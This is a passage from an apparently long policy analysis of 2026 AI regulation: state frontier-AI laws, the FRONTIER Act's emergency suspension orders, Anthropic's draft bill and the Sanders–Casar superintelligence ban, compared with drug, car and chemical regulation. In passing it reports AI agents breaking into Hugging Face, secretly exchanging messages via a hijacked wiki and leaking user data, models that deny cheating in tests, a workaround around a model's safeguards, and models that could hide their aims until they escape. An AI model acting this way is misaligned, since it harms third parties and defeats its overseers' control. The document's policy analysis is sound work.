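| California's SB 53 | The state | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state | No |
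| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Not directly |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor that the company hires | Not settled, because the minimum standards are still to come |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A licensed assessor for the very largest developers, an ordinary auditor for other large ones | Yes for the very largest, no for the others |

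California's law makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million, but a company with a weak framework can comply by following it. The state trusts developers to design their own precautions and checks their claims about those precautions. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to gather evidence while knowledge is poor. They don't regard it as the final form of AI regulation, and they want California to get better at evaluating models.

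The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so someone would have had to judge the safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this clause and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois follows the same model but adds a yearly independent audit, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the bill's main distinguishing feature. The audits should make it harder for a developer to claim falsely that it followed its plan, but the auditor still starts from a plan the developer wrote. In Massachusetts, the Senate has voted to make developers of the most capable models submit them to outside evaluators, who would look for catastrophic risks. The House version has no such provision, and *Massachusetts might become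 the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) notes that the two chambers have only until 5 January to agree.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers. Its sponsors' summary names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Those laws check whether developers keep their promises. For the very largest developers, Congress would replace that check with a judgement of whether their safeguards are adequate, while other developers would still mostly be checked against their promises.

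Among jurisdictions with laws already in force, the EU comes closest to judging whether developers' safeguards are adequate. Developers that sign its code of practice still write their own frameworks and decide what level of risk is acceptable. But the AI Act requires them to assess and reduce the most serious risks, so following a weak plan isn't enough to comply. If the Commission has serious and well-founded concerns about a model, it can demand further safeguards, restrict the model or take it off the market. The code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it must show that it complies with the act in some other way.

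Under the White House Accord, the six companies must form internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). For a month, the auditors will have no common standard to apply. That does little harm if they spend the time learning how the companies work. Once issued, the standards will determine whether auditors can criticise a company's safeguards or only its paperwork.

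### Developers revise their own promises

A law that makes developers keep their promises also encourages them to promise less. But developers were revising their promises before most of these laws took effect, so the laws can't be the main cause of the revisions.

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In May 2025, shortly before releasing a model that needed stricter security, it narrowed its security standard to no longer cover sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it replaced the promise to pause with published safety goals and regular reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors raced ahead.

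OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, because a careful company that stops may lose its place to a careless one. But it makes the company's promise to the public depend on the behaviour of its least careful competitor, and a law that only enforces that promise has the same weakness.

Some revisions improve a plan, and a company that learns more about its models should be able to make them. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both allow this if the developer publishes its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. Neither requires the new plan to be as strict as the old one, although the FRONTIER Act would also require a very large developer to satisfy its assessor.

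Developers can also do more than they have promised. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research is continuing. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

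The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The exact figure comes from a model of AI progress and deserves some caution, but such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments and its competitors can keep training. The delay may still improve safety more than the estimate suggests, because Anthropic's security staff get the full six weeks to work on protecting the weights. Postponing the danger for longer would require other developers to wait too, and no American law makes them do so.

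## Suspending or revising a permission after it is granted

A government that permits something on the wrong conditions can still avoid most of the harm if it corrects the mistake in time. For this to work, the harm has to be noticeable while it is still small, whoever notices it has to tell somebody with the power to act, and stopping the activity has to stop the harm.

Early warning, reporting and reversal can each fail even when the others work. A company may see a fault and not report it, or a regulator may be fully informed but no longer able to shut the system down. If each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, all three would work together only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

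### Five years of Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's painkiller for arthritis, in May 1999. Its main attraction was that it was gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. Merck tested this in the VIGOR trial, giving about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems, but in the results published in November 2000, 0.4 per cent of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen.

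VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation. It had some basis, since aspirin, a related drug, protects the heart, but naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the Vioxx trials in a *Lancet* paper and calculated that the evidence available by the end of 2000 already showed 2.3 times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with the alternatives, with a range from 1.2 to 4.3.

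The FDA's advisers discussed the problem with Vioxx in February 2001, but the label did not carry the new information until April 2002. The agency had no power to dictate the wording, so it had to negotiate with Merck. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial that did have a placebo group. Of about 1,300 patients in each group, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. That is roughly one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year.

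David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate depends on assumptions about who took the drug and for how long, but even a quarter as many cases would be a disaster.

Doctors' reports of side effects could hardly have revealed the danger, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. When a 65-year-old patient has one, the doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller. The birth defects caused by thalidomide were much easier to trace because they were unusual.

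In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order a company to study a safety problem after approval or to change a label, and to fine a company that refuses. The FDA can also now restrict how doctors prescribe a risky drug. Congress told the agency to build a system for searching the medical and insurance records of 100 million patients, so that it could look for excess cases of a common illness without waiting for a doctor to become suspicious. These were the right changes, because withdrawing a drug had never been the difficulty, and Merck could stop selling Vioxx within days once it decided to.

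### Recalls and the Cruise suspension

American carmakers certify their own cars, so the government relies on recalls to deal with dangerous ones. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days. It must also notify the owners and repair the cars for free. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall, though manufacturers usually act first.

The weakness of recalls is that the manufacturer often knows about a defect long before anyone else. Some engineers at General Motors knew in the early 2000s that the ignition switch in several small cars could slip out of position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The company began recalling the cars only in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA staff had twice considered a formal investigation and decided against it.

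Owners also leave many recalled cars unrepaired. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only about two-thirds of recalled vehicles were repaired. Software updates reach more cars. When Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to change their driver-assistance software, most owners did not have to take them in for service. But a quick fix may not work, and four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the update had.

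California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can immediately suspend a company's permit for driverless taxis, as it did with Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

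Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging that followed. The department learned about it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

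A law firm that Cruise hired gave a slightly more favorable account. It found that employees had tried to play the whole video but had a poor internet connection, and that they had chosen to rely on the video instead of describing what it showed. More than 100 people at Cruise already knew about the dragging, but none of those at the meeting mentioned it. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. It recalled 950 cars to correct their software, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

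Conditions in the Cruise case were nearly ideal for a regulator, because the accident happened on a public street, cameras recorded it, and the company could take its cars off the road. Even so, the DMV might have continued to believe an incomplete account if it had relied on Cruise alone.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a similar power over frontier models. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The possible harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. It must also result from the model providing help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading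 the control of its developer or user.

An order could cover development and internal use as well as release. It could stop a training run or let it continue only with particular security measures. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by transferring the same abilities to a new model.

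The Secretary could quickly issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if there was no time. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing and the Secretary 30 days to decide the case, which might leave only five days to issue a final order. A final order would require a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding on the current facts. A company that disobeyed could be liable for $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

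Every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it, and describe any correction that could remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those criteria or the risk was no longer imminent, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. These are good protections for the developer, but the criteria may be hard to write, because the government would again have to specify an adequate safeguard, this time during an emergency. The bill lets the Secretary suspend a model even if nobody knows how to make it safe, and in that case the Secretary could write little more than that the danger must end.

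Another provision could discourage the government from preparing methods for judging the danger. Staff must apply such methods and write a technical assessment before the Secretary makes the finding, but only if the Secretary has already published the methods. It would be better to require publication in advance, with an exception for dangers that nobody foresaw.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. That list omits chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said the draft represented proposals it had already published, according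 to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

Anthropic's draft differs most from the FRONTIER Act in the role it gives the court. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not suspend a model itself. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Under the FRONTIER Act, the suspension would take effect before court review. A judge could review only a final order, apart from constitutional claims, and could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

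The judge in Anthropic's version would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not issuing one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, criticised the lack of licences for evaluators. He expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The quality of audits also matters for suspension, because a department that has to prove its case needs somebody inside the company to find the evidence.

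After the export-control order of 12 June took Fable and Mythos offline, Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, since a judge who asked for evidence might have stopped the order within a day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the order rested on a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround.

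Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the company's draft bill by comparing it to the law on urgent dangers at work. He accepted that the standard of proof could not be so high that the government never used the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to take a model down before the dispute is argued. He also pointed out that a judge can halt work at a dangerous workplace without first hearing from the employer.

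A court does not have to be slow. The problem with Anthropic's draft is that it combines a court that gives no deference with a one-sided list of harms to consider. If the judge could halt a model for a week on the government's evidence alone, then hear both sides, the draft would protect developers from another episode like June's without leaving a dangerous model running while the two sides argue.

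Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls, the power the government had used in June. But The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the draft would bar every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model, so it is unclear how much of that power would remain. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause that covers even the president, but it applies only to action taken because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who gave a different reason might avoid it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the parts of its draft that override state laws. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and escaped models better than the FRONTIER Act's.

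### Proving that a catastrophe is imminent

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires only the risk to be present, so any model with a serious flaw would qualify, even if the catastrophe could be years away. A judge might well reject that reading because it makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless. But if the catastrophe itself must be imminent, the Secretary could have to wait until an attack has begun before acting.

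American drug law has had a comparable power since 1962. The health secretary can suspend a drug at once if it is an "imminent hazard" to public health. Joseph Califano used the power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The drug's defenders argued that the law required a crisis, but a federal court disagreed in *Forsham v. Califano* and upheld the suspension. Califano relied on evidence that patients had already died, and no later secretary used the power for decades.

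Aviation officials have had to judge a danger from a forecast. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the model might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its service life, or one every few years, which may not sound imminent. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

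For AI, the most convincing evidence would be an event outside a test that showed only luck was now preventing a catastrophe. For example, thieves might copy the weights of a model that assessors already knew could design a pathogen, a model might disable its developer's monitoring during ordinary work, or a method that removes nearly all of a model's safeguards might spread online.

Finding one way around a model's safeguards is much weaker evidence for suspending a permission. Anthropic seems right to have argued that if a single narrow workaround were enough to recall Fable, the same standard would stop nearly every new model. But the company also says that somebody will probably find a way around nearly all of a model's safeguards someday, so developers and the government should agree beforehand on how to respond.

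Both bills put the burden of proof on the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supported the order, but would not have to prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not. The lower standard makes sense because a suspension can be worth its cost even when a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose a 45-day suspension costs the developer and its customers $2 billion and would prevent the catastrophe if one were coming. It is worth the cost if the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe is above 20 per cent, or if the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is above 0.2 per cent.

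No current test can distinguish a 0.2 per cent chance from a 0.02 per cent chance, and an official could use the larger loss to justify suspending almost anything. That is a good reason to make the first suspension easy to impose but short, and to require better evidence for each renewal. The developer should also have to produce the information only it has, such as its logs and internal test results, because otherwise it could defeat an order by knowing as little as possible about its own model.

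### Which AI harms a regulator could still correct

| Harm | Early warning | Who might report it | Effect of a suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud or ordinary hacking with a model on the developer's servers | Usually | Victims, banks, the developer | Stops further use |
| Agents that damage customers' systems | Usually | Customers | Stops further damage |
| Break-ins by agents used inside the developer | Sometimes | The developer or the victims | Works if no copy has escaped |
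| A biological attack planned with a model on the developer's servers | Only in the logs | The developer | Works only before the attack |
| Misuse of a model that anyone can download | Sometimes | Victims, researchers | Cannot reach existing copies |
| A model that hides its aims until it can escape | Perhaps none | Perhaps nobody | Too late after an escape |

Correction is realistic for the first two. They cause many small harms before a large one, the victims have their own reasons to complain, and the developer can change or withdraw the model. A developer can withdraw a model quickly. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company shut off both models late on the day of the June order. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and customers had access again on 1 July. If Anthropic was right about the evidence, the order was a damaging mistake,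 but the damage stopped once the government lifted it.

Switching off the model would not stop an epidemic that a biological attack had already started. The chance to intervene comes earlier, while the attacker is still asking questions and buying equipment, and these preparations are likely to be visible only in the developer's logs. Anthropic began keeping customer data from Fable for 30 days so that it could investigate ways around the safeguards, but a weapons project could easily last longer than that. A regulator could require developers to keep conversations flagged by a filter for longer, without keeping everyone else's.

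Once a developer has published a model's weights, even perfect reporting comes too late to stop others from using the model. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. It would not bind an unrelated person who had downloaded the model and ran it alone. If the developer first offered the model only through its own servers for several months, it could still correct problems during that time. Real use would reveal common failures, though probably not the rare ones that matter most.

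Models can also cause harm before they are released, when there is no release to suspend. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on unreleased models. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts their number at about 700. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also taken over a German wiki to exchange messages, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a private Australian government health portal. LawAI reports that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed serious containment failures of their own by late August.

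These incidents were warnings that a regulator could have learned from, and the harm was bearable because apparently nobody died. But the law must ensure that the regulator hears about such incidents. The FRONTIER Act would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and require large developers to summarise the risks of internal use at least every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the government. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among these, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the guidance does not bind companies or courts.

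The regulator also needs sources outside the company, as the DMV did with Cruise. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but the official in charge could ignore those reports while having to review every report from a developer. When a developer would rather hide an incident, reports from outside the company should take priority. A requirement to promptly review credible reports from employees, cloud providers and victims would take few resources.

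Suspending or revising a permission would not help much with a model that behaved well until it could copy itself beyond its developer's control. There might be no small failures to learn from, and an order to stop would come too late for the developer to obey. Safeguards against that danger, and against models that anyone can download helping people make weapons, have to be adequate before the government gives permission.

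## Prohibition and how a ban is defined and ended

A government that bans a model must specify which systems the ban covers and what would end the ban, although it has no safeguards to judge.

### Would the ban cover models already on sale?

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their first summary, on 3 September 2026, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. The bill they introduced on 23 September covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

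The change matters because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the first announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. If Brockman was right, the first definition would have outlawed a product that had just gone on sale.

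Under the later definition, whether the law forbids a model depends on which humans it is compared with and how officials count tasks. Suppose a model beats the average adult at 85 tasks out of 100 but beats specialists at only 40. The law would forbid it if "human performance" means the average adult's and allow it if the phrase means a specialist's. Suppose also that programming is one of the 40, and an official counts it as 30 tasks, one for each programming language. The model then beats specialists at 69 tasks out of 129, which is most of them, so the law would forbid it under either reading even though the model has not changed.

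The bill's list of precursor traits extends the ban much further. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen explains that the bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and would outlaw any system with even one of them. The traits include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, hack into computers, deceive people and help design weapons. Schlangen argues that current models already qualify by the sponsors' own account, because the sponsors said in their press release that today's models could hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI.

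Reason is a libertarian magazine with little sympathy for the bill, but Schlangen is right about this. In the UK institute's tests, leading models broke into networks and denied cheating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but a model needs only one of the traits.

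The bill would probably ban the leading models rather than pause them. It forbids possessing such a system as well as building one, so a hospital running a downloaded copy could be breaking the law. A developer could also go to prison for ignoring an obvious risk that its model had one of the traits, because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a word like "greatly" makes that challenge more likely.

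Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. A narrower ban would be easier to defend, but it would still need a definition of recursive self-improvement, and the current bill uses the term once without defining it. Researchers already use models to write code and run experiments, so the law would have to distinguish projects in which a model assists the researcher from projects that the model runs while the researcher watches.

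### The permits that follow the pause

The bill would immediately pause development of other advanced AI. Stan reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

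*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that developers would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their computer systems and data centres. The secretary could keep changing the definition of "advanced" as the technology developed. A company that broke the rules could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and the government could bar individual employees from the industry for 10 years.

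The movable threshold avoids a fault in the FRONTIER Act, which would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. But the movable threshold also gives one official enormous power over an industry. According to a summary by Congress Docket, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill would require Congress to approve any new definition of an advanced system. That process would be slower but harder to abuse.

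The department might have few models to approve. By late 2026 a model trained with more than 10^25 operations would be unusual if it could not hack, deceive or speed up AI research, and any one of those abilities would put it under the permanent ban. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might make a banned model lawful by training the ability out of it. Officials would then need a test to determine whether the model had lost the ability or merely stopped showing it, and whether a user could restore it with a little retraining, although the ban was supposed to avoid these questions.

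### Limiting computing power instead

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define their ban by how much computing power a developer uses, so inspectors would not have to measure what a model can do. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

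The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Some models near the frontier when they wrote had used only slightly more training than the limit allows, such as DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations. They also expected better training methods to make a model at the limit considerably more capable by the time an agreement took effect.

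To stop secret training, the draft would forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored buildings. If each chip performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations. They could reach 10^22 in two weeks, so the rule is much better at preventing very large runs than unapproved medium-sized ones.

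Any fixed limit of this kind weakens as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/3^*t* after *t* years and will fall below a limit *L* after ln(*C*/*L*)/ln 3 years. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would become possible under the 10^24 limit in about 4.2 years, and one that takes 10^25 in about 2.1 years.

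Governments could not keep tightening the limits for long, because dividing the 16-chip allowance by three every year would reduce it to a single chip in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't want governments to monitor those. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, which is equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

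For these reasons they would ban some research as well as large training runs. They say banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the limit last. Inspectors can count operations fairly objectively, but deciding which research "advances towards" superintelligence is much harder. A method that makes training a self-driving car more efficient may do the same for a chatbot. In medium-sized runs, inspectors would check that developers used only methods on an approved list. This avoids arguments about a researcher's purpose, but it also forbids many harmless new methods until somebody adds them to the list.

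The draft would let people keep using existing models, which makes it milder than the Sanders–Casar bill in one respect. But Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. METR's estimate suggests that AI is near that point or already past it. An agreement signed now would probably need more intrusive controls than those Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025.

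### Ozone, lead, food additives and asbestos

Some bans on dangerous substances have been far easier to define than others. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, began with a list of eight chemicals. Five were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, and three were halons, used in fire extinguishers. A chemist can tell whether a cylinder contains one of them, and scientists could estimate how much ozone each would destroy. Governments added more chemicals as evidence accumulated.

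Governments also tightened the limits on CFCs as substitutes appeared. The original treaty only required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992 chemical companies had alternatives for most uses, and governments agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996 and in poorer ones later.

Some uses had no substitute yet, so the governments wrote an exemption for essential uses. A use qualified only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and no acceptable alternative was technically and economically feasible. Countries applied for a quantity, an expert panel reviewed the request, and the treaty's members voted on it. Most of the exempted CFCs went into asthma inhalers. As companies developed inhalers with other propellants, the exemptions shrank and then ended.

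The ozone treaty is probably the most successful ban of its kind, even though the substitutes for CFCs caused problems. When the United States banned the most common CFC inhaler at the end of 2008, its replacements were still under patent. Anupam Jena and colleagues found in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the average amount patients paid for a prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban. Many of the gases that replaced CFCs also turned out to warm the climate strongly, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

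A ban on lead in petrol was just as easy to define, because an inspector needed only to measure grams of lead per gallon. American regulators lowered the limit in stages, to 0.1 grams per leaded gallon in 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Refiners could raise petrol's octane rating in other ways at a modest cost. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980 alone, as lead use declined. Small piston aircraft kept an exemption because many of their engines needed very high octane and no replacement fuel was widely available, and many still burn leaded fuel.

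The Delaney Clause shows how a ban can grow without a new decision by lawmakers. In 1958 Congress prohibited any food additive "found to induce cancer" in people or animals, at any dose. At the time, chemists could detect many substances only at parts per million. By the 1980s they could detect some at parts per billion or less, so the clause threatened foods that had seemed free of carcinogens in 1958.

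The FDA tried to make an exception for trivial risks. In 1986 it decided to allow Orange No. 17, a cosmetic dye that had caused cancer in animals, under a similar clause for colourings. The agency put the lifetime risk to a user at no more than one in 19 billion. If every American had used the dye for life, there would have been roughly a one in 80 chance of a single case. The D.C. Circuit overturned the decision in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) because Congress had left no room for exceptions.

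Congress retreated from the Delaney Clause when the ban threatened something people wanted. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and after a public outcry Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the tumours arose through a mechanism that did not apply to people. In 1996 Congress also exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" that they would cause no harm.

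The precursor list in the Sanders–Casar bill has the same weakness. The bill bans a system if it displays one of the listed traits, apparently in any amount. As testers get better at drawing out deception, they will find it in smaller and less dangerous models, and those models will become illegal even though they are no more dangerous than before. Setting a minimum level would fix this, but somebody would have to choose that level.

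Asbestos was easy enough to identify but hard to ban because people made so many things from it. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule banning nearly all asbestos products, from roofing to brake linings, in stages over seven years. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule. The law required the EPA to choose the least burdensome adequate remedy, and the court found that the agency had not properly considered any option between its existing rules and a ban. The court also calculated that the rule would cost $200–300 million for asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings and save about seven lives.

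The judges were also concerned about substitutes. The EPA had evidence that other brake linings might stop cars less reliably, but it had not weighed the deaths that could result against the cancers the ban would prevent. Companies could apply for a waiver if no substitute appeared in time. The court held that the waiver was not enough because it made companies prove they deserved an exception, when the law required the EPA to justify the ban.

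The ruling discouraged the EPA from using that power again for decades. The agency did not ban the main remaining form of asbestos until 2024, after Congress had changed the law. By the time of the 1989 rule, though, American asbestos use had fallen by more than 90 per cent from its 1973 peak, as companies faced lawsuits and found other materials. The court defeat therefore mattered less for asbestos than for other chemicals that the EPA might have banned.

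The lead rule limits the poison itself, and a gram of lead does as much harm in 2026 as it did in 1976. A limit on training operations also relies on a quantity that inspectors can measure, but operations are only a proxy for a model's abilities, and developers get more ability from the same number of operations every year.

### What would end the ban

The Sanders–Casar bill's permanent ban on superintelligence sets no condition for ending it. Even if researchers solved every safety problem, superintelligence would stay illegal until Congress passed another law. The rule is at least clear, and officials would not have to decide when the danger has passed.

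The pause on other advanced AI can end, but the conditions for ending it concern the department, not the technology. Once the department had hired its staff and published its rules, the pause could end even if nobody had learned anything new about making models safe. It could also continue long after the dangers were under control if Congress refused to fund the department.

In March 2026, Sanders had already proposed a simpler way to end a ban in another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop anyone from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* notes that this later law would have to end the moratorium expressly. Congress could not lift the moratorium by accident, but a small group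 of senators might be able to keep it in force by blocking the later law.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably". It does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree or how to measure public support.

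| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would end the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill, permanent ban | Superintelligence and any system with a precursor trait | Only a new law |
| Sanders–Casar bill, pause | Other development above 10^25 operations | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
| Data-centre moratorium | New or upgraded AI data centres | A later AI law that expressly ends it |
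| MIRI draft agreement | Training above 10^24 operations and some research | A judgement that AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |

Scher and colleagues give more detailed conditions than the statement. Governments might lift their ban once researchers had spent several years successfully solving problems in making AI do what people intend, and once experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also want strong controls on misuse and a single cautious project under international supervision. A record of solved problems is better evidence than a vote because it shows whether the experts' predictions came true. But that record would come from weaker systems, and the methods might fail on a much stronger one.

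Scientific consensus can also be wrong. Cardiologists believed that suppressing extra heartbeats helped patients until the CAST trial showed otherwise, and the harm was terrible but limited. If scientists wrongly agreed that superintelligence was safe, there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

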